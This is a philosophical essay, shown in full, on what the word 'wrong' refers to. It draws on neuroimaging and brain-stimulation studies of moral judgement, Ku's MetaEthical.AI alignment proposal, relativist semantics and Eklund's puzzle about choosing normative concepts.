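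We most need to compare "wrong" and "not wrong" verdicts on the same kind of act. Parkinson and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, but they say their study lacked the statistical power to detect one. With 14 stories about each kind of act, a participant who condemned half of them gave only seven "wrong" and seven "not wrong" verdicts. Nobody could tell, either, when during a 22-second story she had made up her mind.

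An experiment published in the same year dealt with the timing by separating moral deliberation, in which a person weighs considerations, from the moral verdict, in which she commits to a conclusion. Activity in the anterior insula and basal ganglia on both sides of the brain correlated with committing to "wrong" rather than "not wrong". Such a signal might help an investigator find out whether Ana's recoil from the surgeon was already a verdict or only a feeling she then weighed. But it wouldn't show which function she was applying, because L, M and M* all return "wrong" for some acts and the signal could accompany that output in each case.

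Differences in brain activity can also reflect how hard a case is. For *Deconstructing the brain's moral network*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and Dalgleish scanned 38 people as they decided what they would do in 24 situations. Some were moral and difficult, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the family. Others were moral and easy, such as whether to help an injured child by the road. Difficult moral decisions increased activity in the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and reduced it in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain. Easy moral decisions had the opposite effect. So if Ana's brain responds differently to the surgeon and to the murder for an inheritance, the reason may only be that she finds one case harder.

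The study closest to the contrast between L and M is Schaich Borg, Hynes and colleagues' *Consequences, Action, and Intention as Factors in Moral Judgments*. Moral scenarios that differed only in the amount of harm produced activity in much the same brain areas as comparable non-moral choices. *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, by May, Workman and colleagues, cites the study as evidence that distinct areas are involved when people resolve dilemmas using the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. This is some evidence that brains register the distinction on which M depends. But the brain of someone who judges by L might register it too, since she can understand the surgeon's plan without thinking it matters morally.

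### What information the activity carries

A brain region can have the same average activity in two conditions but a different pattern of activity in each. Suppose a region has two voxels, and their activity is 3 and 1 when Ana reads about a deliberate harm but 1 and 3 when she reads about an accident. The average is 2 both times, but a program trained on enough examples could identify from the pattern which kind of story she is reading. Researchers call this multivoxel pattern analysis or, more loosely, decoding.

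*Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions* (Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues, 2013) reports that patterns of activity in the right temporoparietal junction distinguish intentional from accidental harms. Differences between participants in these patterns also predicted differences in their moral judgements. The effects were specific to that region, and the researchers did not find the distinction in adults with autism.

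This result counts against L as a description of how most people judge, because L's verdicts don't depend on what the agent intended. It is much weaker evidence for M. The bystander who diverts the trolley and the surgeon both act deliberately, knowing that someone will die, but M condemns only the surgeon, because only his plan requires the death. A brain that distinguishes deliberate harms from accidents need not distinguish these two cases, and a function that condemned all deliberate killing could use the same signal.

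Intentions also matter more for some acts than for others. *When minds matter for moral judgment* (Chakroff, Dungan and colleagues, 2015) reports that the brain encodes information about intent for harmful acts such as assault but not for impure ones such as incest. *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame* (Patil, Calò and colleagues, 2017) reports that a network involved in empathy for pain helps to encode harmful outcomes, including unintended ones, and that the severity of people's moral judgements varied with the network's activity. So brains seem to carry the kinds of information that L and M need, but the two functions use it differently.

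*Illuminating the conceptual structure of the space of moral violations* (Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues, 2017) examined how the brain groups wrongs. The 39 participants judged 48 violations and 12 neutral stories. Half of the violations were physical or psychological harms, and half were purity offences involving incest or contact with things like blood. The researchers measured how similar the brain activity patterns for each pair of stories were within small spheres throughout the brain. Harms produced patterns similar to one another in the precuneus, and purity offences did so in the left inferior frontal gyrus. Violations of both kinds produced patterns similar to one another in regions much like those people use to think about other minds.

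Wasserman and colleagues reused data from two earlier articles, one of them Koster-Hale's, so their results are not an independent replication.

A larger study, by Frederic Hopp, René Weber and others, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain*, 64 people rated short descriptions of misdeeds while in the scanner. The researchers used the categories of Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into concerns about care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. As a control, they included breaches of convention, such as drinking coffee with a spoon. A shared network responded to every kind of moral violation, but a program could identify from finer patterns which foundation a person was judging. Hopp compares this to a part of the visual system that responds to both houses and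 faces, but with different patterns.

The result is impressive, but the program recovered a fact about the description the participant had just read, which anyone could have learned by looking at her screen. To separate L from M, a decoder would have to show why she condemned one act and cleared another in the same category. The surgeon and the bystander, for example, both cause a death.

### Disturbing the process

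Imaging shows that brain activity accompanies a judgement, and an intervention can show that the judgement depends on that activity. *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation* (Young, Camprodon and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments that used magnetic pulses to interfere briefly with this region, one before participants made moral judgements and the other while they made them. In both, participants relied less on what the agent had believed or intended. In particular, they judged failed attempts to do harm more leniently.

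Researchers in this field often combine two intentions with two outcomes to make four cases. In the table, a man hands his uncle a drink. When he means harm, his motive is the inheritance.

| Case | What he believes | What happens | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful harm | The drink is poisoned | The uncle dies | wrong | wrong |
| Attempted harm | The drink is poisoned | The uncle lives | not wrong | not wrong |
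| Accidental harm | The drink is safe | The uncle dies | wrong | not wrong |
| No harm | The drink is safe | The uncle lives | not wrong | not wrong |

The effect on attempts therefore can't separate L from M, because nobody dies and both functions return "not wrong". *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome* notes that people usually judge attempted harms more harshly than accidental ones, which neither function does. Accidents would separate the two functions. If stimulation made people condemn accidents that they would otherwise excuse, that would suggest that they normally excuse them because of what the agent believed, which fits M but not L.

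The evidence from brain stimulation is mixed. *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction* describes inconsistent results, with stimulation sometimes changing verdicts on attempted harms and sometimes on accidental ones. In *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015) passed a weak electric current through both temporo-parietal junctions. According to a table in *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, people blamed attempted harms less when the current ran one way and successful harms more when it ran the other way.

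It is also unclear what the region contributes. Jeurissen, Sack and colleagues (2014), in *TMS affects moral judgment, showing the role of DLPFC and TPJ*, stimulated it while people considered dilemmas. The same table reports that these people made fewer utilitarian decisions in impersonal cases, where the agent doesn't harm anyone up close. Obeso, Moisa and colleagues (2018), in *A causal role for right temporo-parietal junction in signaling moral conflict*, list three things the region might do when people decide whether to donate money: supply the motive to help, signal a conflict between moral and material values, or track their reputation.

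But if the brain region works out what an agent was trying to do, stimulating it might give Ana's judgement function a poorer description of the act without changing the function itself. The Yasawans' norm against speculating about minds may similarly keep information from their judgement functions. Alternatively, attending to intentions might be part of the function, in which case the stimulation changes the function for a few minutes. Young's experiments are compatible with both explanations, because the investigator has to decide where gathering the facts ends and judging them begins.

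### If moral judgement isn't one process

Young and Dungan (2012) give a possible answer to the question *Where in the brain is morality?* in their subtitle, "Everywhere and maybe nowhere". Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley, two of Parkinson's co-authors, go further in *Are moral judgments unified?* (2014). They consider whether content, phenomenology (what making the judgement feels like), force, form, function or brain mechanisms unite moral judgements and set them apart from others, and conclude that none of these does. They therefore recommend that researchers study carefully defined groups of moral judgements instead of generalising from a few examples to moral judgement as a whole.

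If they are right, the view that "wrong" refers to the function in the speaker's head may have a problem. Ana might have one process that condemns harm, another that condemns lying and a third that condemns incest, and these might share nothing but the word she uses to report them. "The function in her head" would then refer to nothing, just as "the king of Sparta" refers to nothing when Sparta has two kings.

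But a single function can have several mechanisms. Suppose an engineer builds a calculator with one circuit for numbers below 57 and another for larger ones. It still computes addition, as long as both circuits give the right sums. Likewise, if Ana calls an act wrong whenever at least one of her three processes flags it, a single judgement function returns "wrong" in exactly those cases. A single unified circuit could also compute a function as gerrymandered as M*. So evidence about whether the brain mechanism is unified is only weak evidence about whether the function is, and vice versa.

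This reply needs a rule for combining the processes, because real acts often trigger more than one. When a lie would save a life, for example, the process that responds to dishonesty counts against the lie, and the process that responds to harm counts in its favour. If the brain weighs these considerations together, the rule for weighing them is part of Ana's function. May and colleagues describe the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as a hub where the brain weighs gut feelings against other considerations before it decides. The hub needn't be specific to morality, because a general decision mechanism could apply a moral function.

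The reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it makes functions easy to find, because any set of processes, plus any consistent way of combining them, computes some function of the acts it receives. If Ana's squeamishness about blood also feeds into the hub, one function includes the squeamishness and another leaves it out. Disunity also matters in practice, since an investigator who learned from assault cases how Ana treats intentions would be wrong to assume that she treats them the same way in incest cases.

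### What a decoder can't tell us

A decoder learns from labelled examples. If the labels are Ana's own answers, it learns to predict what she will say, including her mistakes. If some of her verdicts come from squeamishness about blood, the decoder will learn to reproduce those too. At best, it will tell the investigator what he could already learn by interviewing her.

If the labels are the experimenter's categories, the decoder can show at most that the brain responds differently to them. Wasserman and colleagues acknowledge this, comparing their method to supervised learning, in which a program learns categories that someone else has chosen. They say the method can't directly reveal how the brain organises violations on its own. Participants' wider reactions only partly matched the categories. When the researchers sorted the acts into two groups using people's ratings of how disgusting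 or weird they were, among other features, the groups reproduced the division between harm and purity with one error in 48. With three groups, a third of the harms were put in the wrong group.

A badly chosen category can also mislead. Joshua Greene's influential dual-process theory holds that deliberate reasoning produces utilitarian verdicts, such as accepting one death to save five, and that automatic emotional reactions produce the opposite verdicts. Early imaging studies seemed to support it. Kahane, Wiech and colleagues (2011), in *The neural basis of intuitive and counterintuitive moral judgment*, object that such studies did not separate the content of a verdict from whether it was intuitive. If the utilitarian answer is counterintuitive in most of the dilemmas, the scans may show only the brain activity involved in resisting an intuition. May and colleagues add that researchers can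 construct dilemmas in which the utilitarian answer is intuitive.

The same physical process can also fit more than one description of what it computes. Suppose a circuit in Ana's brain has two inputs and one output, each either high or low, and the output is high only when both inputs are high. One investigator reads a high input as "this feature is present" and a high output as "wrong", and concludes that the circuit classifies an act as wrong when it has both features. Another reads a high input as "this feature is absent" and a high output as "not wrong", and concludes that the circuit classifies an act as wrong when it has *at least one* of them. The investigators agree about every voltage, so to decide between their descriptions they would have to look beyond the circuit, at what makes the inputs go high and whether Ana blames people when the output is high. Brain data can help with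 that, but only alongside evidence about what she sees and does.

Finally, we can't tell from a mechanism alone which of its operations are errors, as the example of the calculator struck by a cosmic ray showed. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex give more utilitarian answers to dilemmas, according to May and colleagues. Suppose that Ana suffers such damage and no longer recoils from the surgeon. The scan would show the same lesion whether she had always been trying to apply L and the damage removed a distortion, or she used to apply M and the damage destroyed part of what she needed to do it.

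Assuming that a damaged brain must be the faulty one relies on a standard of normal functioning, and psychologists don't always treat the normal brain as the one that judges correctly. In Greene's theory, healthy people's emotional reactions are heuristics that are fairly insensitive to consequences. Someone who judges by L will take this insensitivity as evidence that the reactions are errors, but someone who judges by M may answer that a reaction to killing people as a means *ought* to be insensitive to consequences.

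### A complete model of the brain

Perhaps these difficulties arise because present methods are crude. June Ku, a programmer with a background in academic philosophy, has tried to say what we could work out with perfect data. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) presents Ku's project, MetaEthical.AI, which aims to give an AI system an ethical goal by defining what people value. The project assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world and of every adult human brain in it. Such a model specifies which states cause which others and what would happen if one were changed. Ku wrote the theory as a computer program, in a language based on set theory, so that no step could remain vague.

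The procedure begins by looking for the decision algorithm that a brain implements. This is a mathematical description in terms of credences (degrees of belief) and preferences instead of neurons. Ku's outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, requires a translation from brain states to states of the algorithm such that two routes always lead to the same result. Let *s* be a brain state, B the rule that takes the brain from one state to the next, D the corresponding rule for the algorithm, and *f* the translation. In simplified form, the requirement is that

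*f*(B(*s*)) = D(*f*(*s*)).

On the left, we let the brain run for a moment and then translate the result. On the right, we translate first and then run the algorithm. If the two sides always give the same result, the algorithm's structure matches the brain's.

Many algorithms could pass this test, so Ku adds further criteria. The best algorithm

- compresses the brain's workings, describing them much more briefly than a list of every state would;
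- has coherent probabilities;
- is instrumentally rational, which means that it chooses suitable means to its ends;
- explains as much as possible of what the brain does.

Coherence and rationality make up what Ku calls charity.

The matching requirement excludes some explanations that a record of verdicts can't. If an algorithm compares the number of deaths under two alternatives, something in Ana's brain has to correspond to that comparison, so an explanation that fits her answers by an entirely different route will fail. But matching doesn't exclude every rival. If we reverse an algorithm that matches her brain, so that it describes her as always picking what she wants least, the causal structure stays the same and the reversed version matches too. Charity, an assumption about Ana's rationality, excludes the reversed version. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that we need some assumption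 of this kind, and Ku supplies one explicitly. Williams would want a stronger one, on which the right interpretation also makes Ana responsive to good reasons.

Next the procedure gives the algorithm's symbols content. The simplest symbols refer to sense experiences, each to its own occurrence. Others are built from these using logical or causal relations, such as "the cause of this and that experience". A commenter doubted that we could find out what someone's desires are about by looking only inside their head. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends with the temperature and flips a switch, but we can't tell whether it is trying to heat or cool the room until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku replied that a person refers to outside things when her reasoning is better explained by thoughts about causes than by thoughts about sensations alone. This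 is closer to Jackson's approach, on which a description picks out the referent, than to Boyd's.

The last step derives Ana's values. Besides preferences about what to do, her brain's algorithm has higher-order criteria for deciding what to value and how to decide. Ku defines a brain's rational utility function as the one its algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions by these criteria while avoiding unrelated distortions. To calculate this function, the program simulates every possible continuation of Ana and combines the values they end up with. A continuation gets more weight if it satisfies her criteria better, if it is still recognisably her (Ku calls this agential identity), and if it is more likely.

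This toy example for Ana uses invented scores and assumes we multiply them. K is the murder-permitting function that Ana would have after taking the pill.

| What happens to Ana | Meets her criteria | Still her | Likelihood | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She hears a case for impartial sympathy and comes to judge by L | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.288 |
| She hears a warning about strong feelings and comes to judge by M | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.256 |
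| Someone slips her the pill and she comes to judge by K | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.002 |

The procedure handles the pill well, since K has almost no influence. But L outweighs M only narrowly. If we decided that the sympathetic Ana had changed a little more and scored her identity at 0.7, her weight would fall to 0.252 and M would outweigh L. We can learn from a complete model of her brain exactly how she would change in each case, but not how much of a change makes her less herself.

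### Uncomputable or unspecified?

When Ku published the code, a commenter expected parts of it to require computations nobody knows how to do, such as mapping each brain to "its rational self's values". Ku invited readers to name a specific function that we can't compute, and knew of only one, the measure of compression. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program measure that Armstrong and Mindermann also use. No program can calculate this in general, but a finite approximation could replace it. Everything else is computable in principle, though the running time might be "super-duper exponentially exponential". Only about 42% of the procedures had an automated test, mostly the easier ones, because code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. Another commenter thought the assumptions made the approach unworkable in practice, but that it might still serve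 as a model of the ideal.

Readers of the later outline had a different worry, that the program might compute the wrong thing. One reader found two gaps in the specification, which brain scans would not fill. The first was that the program only ranked outcomes, so it couldn't compare a middling outcome with an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and planned to have it rank gambles as well. The second was that the compromise between people depends on which outcomes we count as different. Ku answered that this first version takes the list of outcomes as given.

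In the longest exchange, a reader asked how Ku could tell a distortion from a rational value, since "One person's bias may be another person's taste". Ku defined distortions as changes in value that don't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order criteria, and expected them to include the effects of noise, bias and mere association. The reader found this strange, because much of what makes a person unique seems to lie in her distortions. Ku replied that every simulation has to place the person in some circumstances, and that the notion is meant only to guard against their influence, not to cover all irrationality.

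So Ana's squeamishness isn't a distortion in Ku's sense, because she has it before the simulation starts. It disappears only if her higher-order criteria reject it. This answer is better than the investigator's earlier ones because it places the standard of error in Ana and identifies where to look for it. But it helps only if she has a criterion that applies to the case. If she has never formed a view, even implicitly, about whether disgust should influence her verdicts, an accurate model will show that she has none.

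| Step | What the complete model supplies | What Ku has to stipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the algorithm | Every causal connection in the brain, and which algorithms match them | That compression, charity and breadth of explanation decide between the matches, and how much each counts |
| Assigning content | Ana's sense experiences and the way she reasons from them | That experiences refer to themselves and all other content is built from them |
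| Deriving values | Her higher-order criteria, once there is an algorithm, and what she would value after any course of events | That those criteria have authority, and how to measure improvement and identity |

One commenter challenged the whole right-hand column, arguing that a being that knew every physical fact about Ana could predict her next movement from physics alone, without referring to her beliefs or wants. If we say that an algorithm explains her brain *better*, we should say for whom. The commenter would want such a being to model him by his own standards of what counts as a belief or a desire. Ku holds that physical states really are beliefs and desires when they play the right role, so the attributions can be true whoever makes them. That is a respectable position in the philosophy of mind, but the criteria reflect Ku's account of the right role, and a rival account could lead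 to a different algorithm for the same brain.

Ku has proposed checking the theory by applying it to our own concept of "ought" and seeing whether the concept matches what the program computes. If "wrong", as Ana uses it, turned out to refer to something other than the output of the last step, the theory would contradict itself. But the check would use the theory's own criteria to determine what her concept refers to, so a mistaken criterion could go undetected.

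## Does the choice of function depend on who is choosing?

Ku had to stipulate what makes one description of Ana's brain better than another, and a different programmer could have stipulated something else. But people have different roles here, so this alone doesn't show that "wrong" has no referent of its own and that each person simply picks a function. Ana, as a speaker, might make "wrong" refer to her own standard just by using the word. An investigator has to decide whose verdicts to collect and which to treat as mistakes. Anyone deciding how to act can ask whether to be guided by what "wrong" refers to at all.

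Whether "wrong" refers to the same property for everyone is a separate issue from whether investigators agree and why anyone should care. Even if "wrong" refers to M's property whoever uses it, two investigators could reach different conclusions because they used different error models, and Sally could accept that an act was wrong and still ask why she should care.

### Is "wrong" like "I"?

In 1990 James Dreier defended a view he called speaker relativism, on which "wrong" refers to different properties when different people use it, much as "I" refers to different people. *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement* (Dreier 2009) explains the view with David Kaplan's distinction between character and content. An expression's character is the rule a competent speaker has to know, such as that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. Its content is what it contributes on a particular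 occasion. The character of "wrong" is a rule that determines a property from the speaker's moral system.

| Speaker | Judges by | What she asserts with "The surgeon did wrong" | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | M | He killed someone as a means. | Yes |
| Sally | L | He left more people dead than he had to. | No |

The view is attractive mainly because it explains why people's moral judgements usually move them. If Ana's "wrong" refers by definition to a property of acts that she disapproves of, or would disapprove of under better conditions, she can hardly judge an act wrong and be indifferent to it. The view also requires no special moral properties, since M's property is ordinary and only Ana's way of referring to it is moral. Dreier compares this with "It rained yesterday", which states a fact that anyone could also state by giving the date.

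The obvious problem is that Bob and Sally can't contradict each other. Brogaard's *Moral Contextualism and Moral Relativism* describes several others. Suppose Ana used to judge by M and condemned the surgeon, but now judges by L and clears him. If a friend reminds her of what she used to say, she will probably answer, "I was mistaken." If speaker relativism were true, she ought to say that she was right at the time and only meant something different by "wrong". People do talk that way about "tall". Someone who calls Michael Jordan tall, and later says he isn't because the conversation has turned to professional basketball players, doesn't admit to a mistake but explains that he was comparing Jordan with people in general.

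Reports of belief are also a problem. When Sally says, "Ana believes that the surgeon did wrong," she would be reporting that Ana believes he left more people dead than he had to. But Ana doesn't believe that, because she knows the five survived. "My moral standards are correct" would also be automatically true, whoever said it, although people seem able to doubt it.

Dreier can answer the point about mistakes if the speaker's idealised moral system determines the reference. If full information would have led Ana to L all along, her earlier "wrong" already referred to L's property, and she was mistaken. This answer doesn't help if her standards changed only because of a pill or the passage of time.

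Dreier tries to account for disagreement by comparing "wrong" to "here". Two people standing in different spots can disagree when one says "It's here" and the other says "It's not here", because in their conversation "here" refers to a region that includes them both. Perhaps "wrong" similarly refers to a standard that the people in a conversation share. Gilbert Harman's relativism is of this kind, since on his view a moral statement relies on motivating attitudes that the speaker and the audience have in common. But Ana's and Sally's standards both return "wrong" for the murder for an inheritance and differ on the surgeon, so the part they share gives no verdict on the surgeon, the case they are arguing about. Dreier accepts that some of the problem remains after every such defence.

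### One content for everyone

Andy Egan (2012) tried to keep the link with the speaker without making each speaker talk about something different. He starts from dispositional theories of value like Lewis's. If people's dispositions differ, these theories imply either that nothing is a value, because nothing draws the relevant response from everyone, or that Ana and Sally talk past each other.

Jabbari, Javadi and Legenhausen (2022), in *Relativism of Values and De Se Attitudes*, report that Egan also raised two objections to theories like Dreier's. Both rely on the fact that two people can assert the same content when only one is evaluating. When Ana says that the surgeon did wrong, she asserts that he killed someone as a means. A coroner who judges by L might write the same thing in a report without condemning anyone. If the content were what moved Ana, it should move the coroner too.

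Dreier has a good answer. He always located the moral quality in the way Ana thinks of the property, as the one her own standards condemn, rather than in the content. Jabbari and colleagues add that Egan's own theory faces the same two objections, and that any reply he finds is also available to his opponents.

On that theory, a judgement of value has the same content whoever makes it. Someone who judges that a thing is good ascribes to themselves the property of being disposed to desire to desire it. Dreier compares such contents to a map with an arrow marked "You are here", because they also represent where the believer stands. If "wrong" works similarly, Ana accepts the same content that Sally rejects, so they seem to disagree.

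Dreier uses one of Egan's examples to show that this is not enough. Egan, in Canberra, believes that Sydney is nearby, and someone in Boston believes that it is not. One accepts what the other rejects, but they don't disagree. Egan can reply with Robert Stalnaker's account of assertion, on which a person who asserts something proposes that everyone in the conversation accept it. Nobody in Canberra would propose that a listener in Boston believe that Sydney is nearby, whereas Ana may well propose that Sally share her attitude to the surgeon. This is a plausible account of what Ana and Sally are doing, but Ana's proposal makes sense only if they are alike enough to share the attitude. If they aren't, they are like Yudkowsky's disputants whose functions turn out to differ.

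On John MacFarlane's relativism, moral judgements also have a constant content, but their truth depends on the standards of whoever is assessing them. This explains why Ana says "I was mistaken", since she now assesses her old statement by L. Dreier asks why a difference in standards should count as a disagreement. He imagines a game in which people may say "It is throbby in here" when they have a headache, and listeners without headaches may challenge them. Anyone could learn the rules, but the players wouldn't be disagreeing, because one person merely has a headache and another doesn't. MacFarlane suggests that challenging each other is useful because controversy is uncomfortable and pushes people to bring their attitudes into line. Dreier answers that Ana will feel challenged by Sally's attitude only if she already takes it to conflict with her own.

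Expressivists have a version of the same difficulty if they say that two people disagree when their plans conflict. Suppose Ana plans never to kill anyone as a means, while Sally thinks killing one person to save five is optional. Sally may still have the same plan as Ana, even though they disagree.

Dreier also shows that the theories are more alike than their defenders suggest. Each assigns to "The surgeon did wrong" a function that yields one proposition given Ana's standards and another given Sally's. They differ over whether that function is what Ana believes or only a rule for working out what she believes. So we can't use the formal semantics to choose between them, and the linguistic evidence is less help than one might hope. The fact that people say "I was mistaken" is fairly good evidence against simple speaker relativism, but poor evidence that all speakers share a function, because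 MacFarlane's theory also predicts that they would say it.

### Can an investigator choose neutrally?

Even if "wrong" has the same referent for every speaker, someone has to find out what it is. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded from their theorem that an investigator needs normative assumptions about which behaviour is roughly rational. The investigator makes similar assumptions when deciding whose judgements to use.

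Suppose he has correctly worked out the functions of 100 people, and 45 judge by L, 40 by M and 15 by M*. He wants one function for the whole group.

| How he combines their judgements | Result |
|---|---|
| He takes the function that the largest number of people have. | L |
| He takes the majority verdict on each case. | M* |
| He first excludes everyone who clears the surgeon, because they seem to lack a normal aversion to killing, and then takes either of the above. | M |

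In the second row, the majority verdicts match M* in every case, even though M* has the fewest supporters. When fewer than 1,000 lives are at stake, the people who judge by M and M* agree and outvote the rest by 55 to 45. When 1,000 or more are at stake, those who judge by L and M* agree and win by 60 to 40.

Each procedure has some merit, and more data would not help the investigator choose between them, because he already knows everyone's function. He can't choose the procedure that gives the right result unless he first has a view about which function is right. Excluding people needs particular care, because the reason for excluding them is the verdict in dispute.

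Rawls's way of selecting competent judges avoids that crude bias, but it isn't neutral either. He requires judges to imagine other people's interests as their own, which could change the function they end up with, as the toy model of Ana's sympathies showed. Dropping the requirement could favour a different function.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that it is impossible to benchmark how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark combines a set of examples with a measure of success, such as the proportion of pictures that a program labels correctly. In some of the most widely used sets, an average of 3.3% of the labels are wrong. Researchers can tell because they can usually look at the picture again, but nobody can check a verdict on the surgeon that way. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about "values" instead of "ethics", because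 values always belong to someone and researchers would then have to say whose they mean.

This is sensible advice for avoiding a hidden choice, but it doesn't explain how to make the choice openly. The fact that values belong to people also doesn't imply that wrongness does. A researcher could describe Ana's values carefully without settling whether she is right.

Writers on AI have argued about whether some neutral procedure could discover what humans value. Nate Soares urged the builders of powerful AI systems not to leave their fingerprints on the future. A critic replied that values could develop through many procedures, most of them bad, and that anyone who picks a good one will rely partly on their own values. A defender of Soares compared morality with the rules of chess, which people can be unsure or wrong about even though the rules are definite. The critic thought that uncertainty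 about values is different. Someone unsure of the rules of chess can look them up, but a person who has learned every fact about fish may still not know whether she cares about their suffering, because there is more than one reasonable way to describe her as having preferences.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Soares's defender explained that the aim was a future that doesn't favour the builders' values over everyone else's, not one without any basis in human values. Neutrality between people's values is possible, just as a referee can be impartial between two teams without being neutral about the rules of football. An investigator could give Ana's verdicts and his own the same weight, but he would be relying on the view that people's verdicts deserve equal weight. The critic is right that every procedure relies on some such view.

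The investigator can fix his procedure before he sees any verdicts, then check whether other defensible procedures give the same results. In the example above, all three functions return "wrong" for the murder for an inheritance, so the choice between them makes no difference there. They disagree about the surgeon, so in that case the investigator should report that the answer depends on his assumptions, which is more useful than presenting one of the functions as a discovery.

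None of this makes the reference of "wrong" depend on the investigator. If the word refers to M's property and he reports L because he used the wrong error model, he has made a mistake. The case is different only when nothing about speakers or the world favours one procedure over another, since there may then be no fact for him to get right.

### Why be guided by "wrong"?

Suppose that all the questions about reference have answers and that "wrong" refers to M's property. Matti Eklund argues in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) that a puzzle remains. He asks us to imagine people whose moral words have the same practical role as ours but apply to different acts. Suppose their counterpart of "wrong", written "wrong*", refers to L's property. They avoid wrong* acts and blame people who commit them.

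These people differ from the inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth, who seem to disagree with us. Neither they nor we have to be mistaken about anything. They can agree that the surgeon's act was wrong, in our sense, and we can agree that it was not wrong*, in theirs. But they leave him alone, while we shun him. It seems natural to ask which of us is using the better concept, but the question is hard to put into words.

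| Attempt to ask it | What determines the answer |
|---|---|
| Is it wrong to be guided by "wrong*"? | M, which returns "not wrong", because being guided by a word kills nobody as a means |
| Is it wrong* to be guided by "wrong"? | L, whose verdict depends on how many people die as a result |
| Which word ought we to go by? | Our concept "ought", although the others have "ought*", which may favour the opposite answer |
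| Which word is there most reason to go by? | Our concept of a reason, which could also have a rival |

Every word that could express the question seems to take its meaning from one side or the other. Eklund takes seriously the possibility that there is a real question that no available words express. The alternative is that there is no such question and we only feel that there must be one.

The puzzle matters most to people Eklund calls ardent realists, who think that reality itself favours some ways of acting and valuing over others. The objectivity of wrongness is not enough for them, because wrongness* is just as objective. If both concepts are equally good, reality seems not to favour avoiding wrong acts over avoiding wrong* ones.

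The most promising reply for an ardent realist is to deny that such a rival concept is possible. If practical role determines reference, as Williams's claim of referential stability implies for wrongness, then "wrong*" also refers to wrongness, and its users are mistaken about the surgeon. But this reply covers only concepts with exactly the same role. A concept that guides people's choices as "wrong" does, but makes them feel pity for offenders instead of blame, might have a different referent. We could then ask why anyone should live by a concept with our role rather than one with that role.

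Another reply is that M's property is special because, like a reference magnet, it marks a real division in the world. But the users of "wrong*" could accept this and still ask why they should care about real divisions when they decide what to do.

Yudkowsky would say that the puzzle comes from looking for a standard outside every standard. In his view, two people can't disagree about which function should direct their actions unless they mean the same thing by "should". If we remove every specific meaning from the word, he thinks all that remains is that minds could follow any of a vast range of functions. So Ana has to answer the question by her own standard, and may properly do so, because she has no other way to answer anything.

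This removes the demand for a proof that would convince every possible mind. It is less reassuring about Ana's own choice, because after taking the pill she could defend K, the function that permits murder, in the same way. Yudkowsky can add that our function would still condemn murder, but anyone who raises the puzzle already knows that.

Sharon Street's constructivism makes reasons depend on the person who has them. In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), she holds, roughly, that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. Some of the standards for this scrutiny come from what it is to take oneself to have a reason at all. For example, someone who thinks she has most reason to save the five, and knows she must hurry to do it, can't coherently think she has no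 reason to hurry.

Street accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula, an emperor who wants above all to torture people and whose other values support it, has reason to torture them. On her view, our own standpoint gives us reason to stop him, but we can't truthfully say that he has overlooked a reason. Yudkowsky would still call the torture something Caligula shouldn't do, because he ties "should" to the function that we have. Street is mostly concerned with what each agent has reason to do, which she thinks depends on that agent's own standpoint.

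Her response to the puzzle is otherwise similar. A person can question any one of her values by relying on the others. But if she steps back from all of them at once and asks what to value, she has nothing left that could count as an answer. This does not mean that she should stop valuing things, because that conclusion would also need a standard to support it.

Realists reply that one function is privileged whoever is choosing. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that theories like Street's imply that a coherent person could have no reason to want to avoid a period of future agony. He thought this plainly false, and concluded that some reasons don't depend on what anybody wants. If so, someone who coherently chooses K is mistaken as well as different from us. Street's best-known counter-argument is that evolution has shaped what people value. If independent moral truths played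 no part in this, our values would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. If evolution did somehow track those truths, that would be a more complicated explanation of why we care about our children than the ones biologists already have. David Enoch has answered that survival is at least somewhat good, so creatures that evolved to value it would have started with roughly correct values. This explains the match only if we may assume that survival is good, and Street would say that this assumption relies on one of the values in question.

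Realism doesn't solve Eklund's puzzle, whoever wins that argument. If there are facts about reasons, there may also be facts about reasons*, and people who follow reasons* wouldn't be mistaken about either. The realist still has to show that no rival concept could have an equal claim to guide people.

### When a function judges its own adoption

If Ana has to use her own standard, she might at least check whether adopting it is acceptable by that same standard. Adopting a judgement function is an act, so each function can be applied to it.

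Suppose that Ana is now a surgeon. On ten occasions in her career, she will believe that killing one patient is the only way to save five others. If she adopts L as her guide, she kills one patient each time and the five survive. If she adopts M, she never kills anyone, and the five die when her belief was right but recover anyway when it was wrong.

Adopting L therefore costs ten lives, whatever happens. Adopting M costs five lives for each occasion on which she was right.

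| The facts | Deaths if she adopts L | Deaths if she adopts M | L's verdict on adopting L | L's verdict on adopting M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is right eight times out of ten. | 10 | 40 | not wrong | wrong |
| Ana is right once out of ten. | 10 | 5 | wrong | not wrong |
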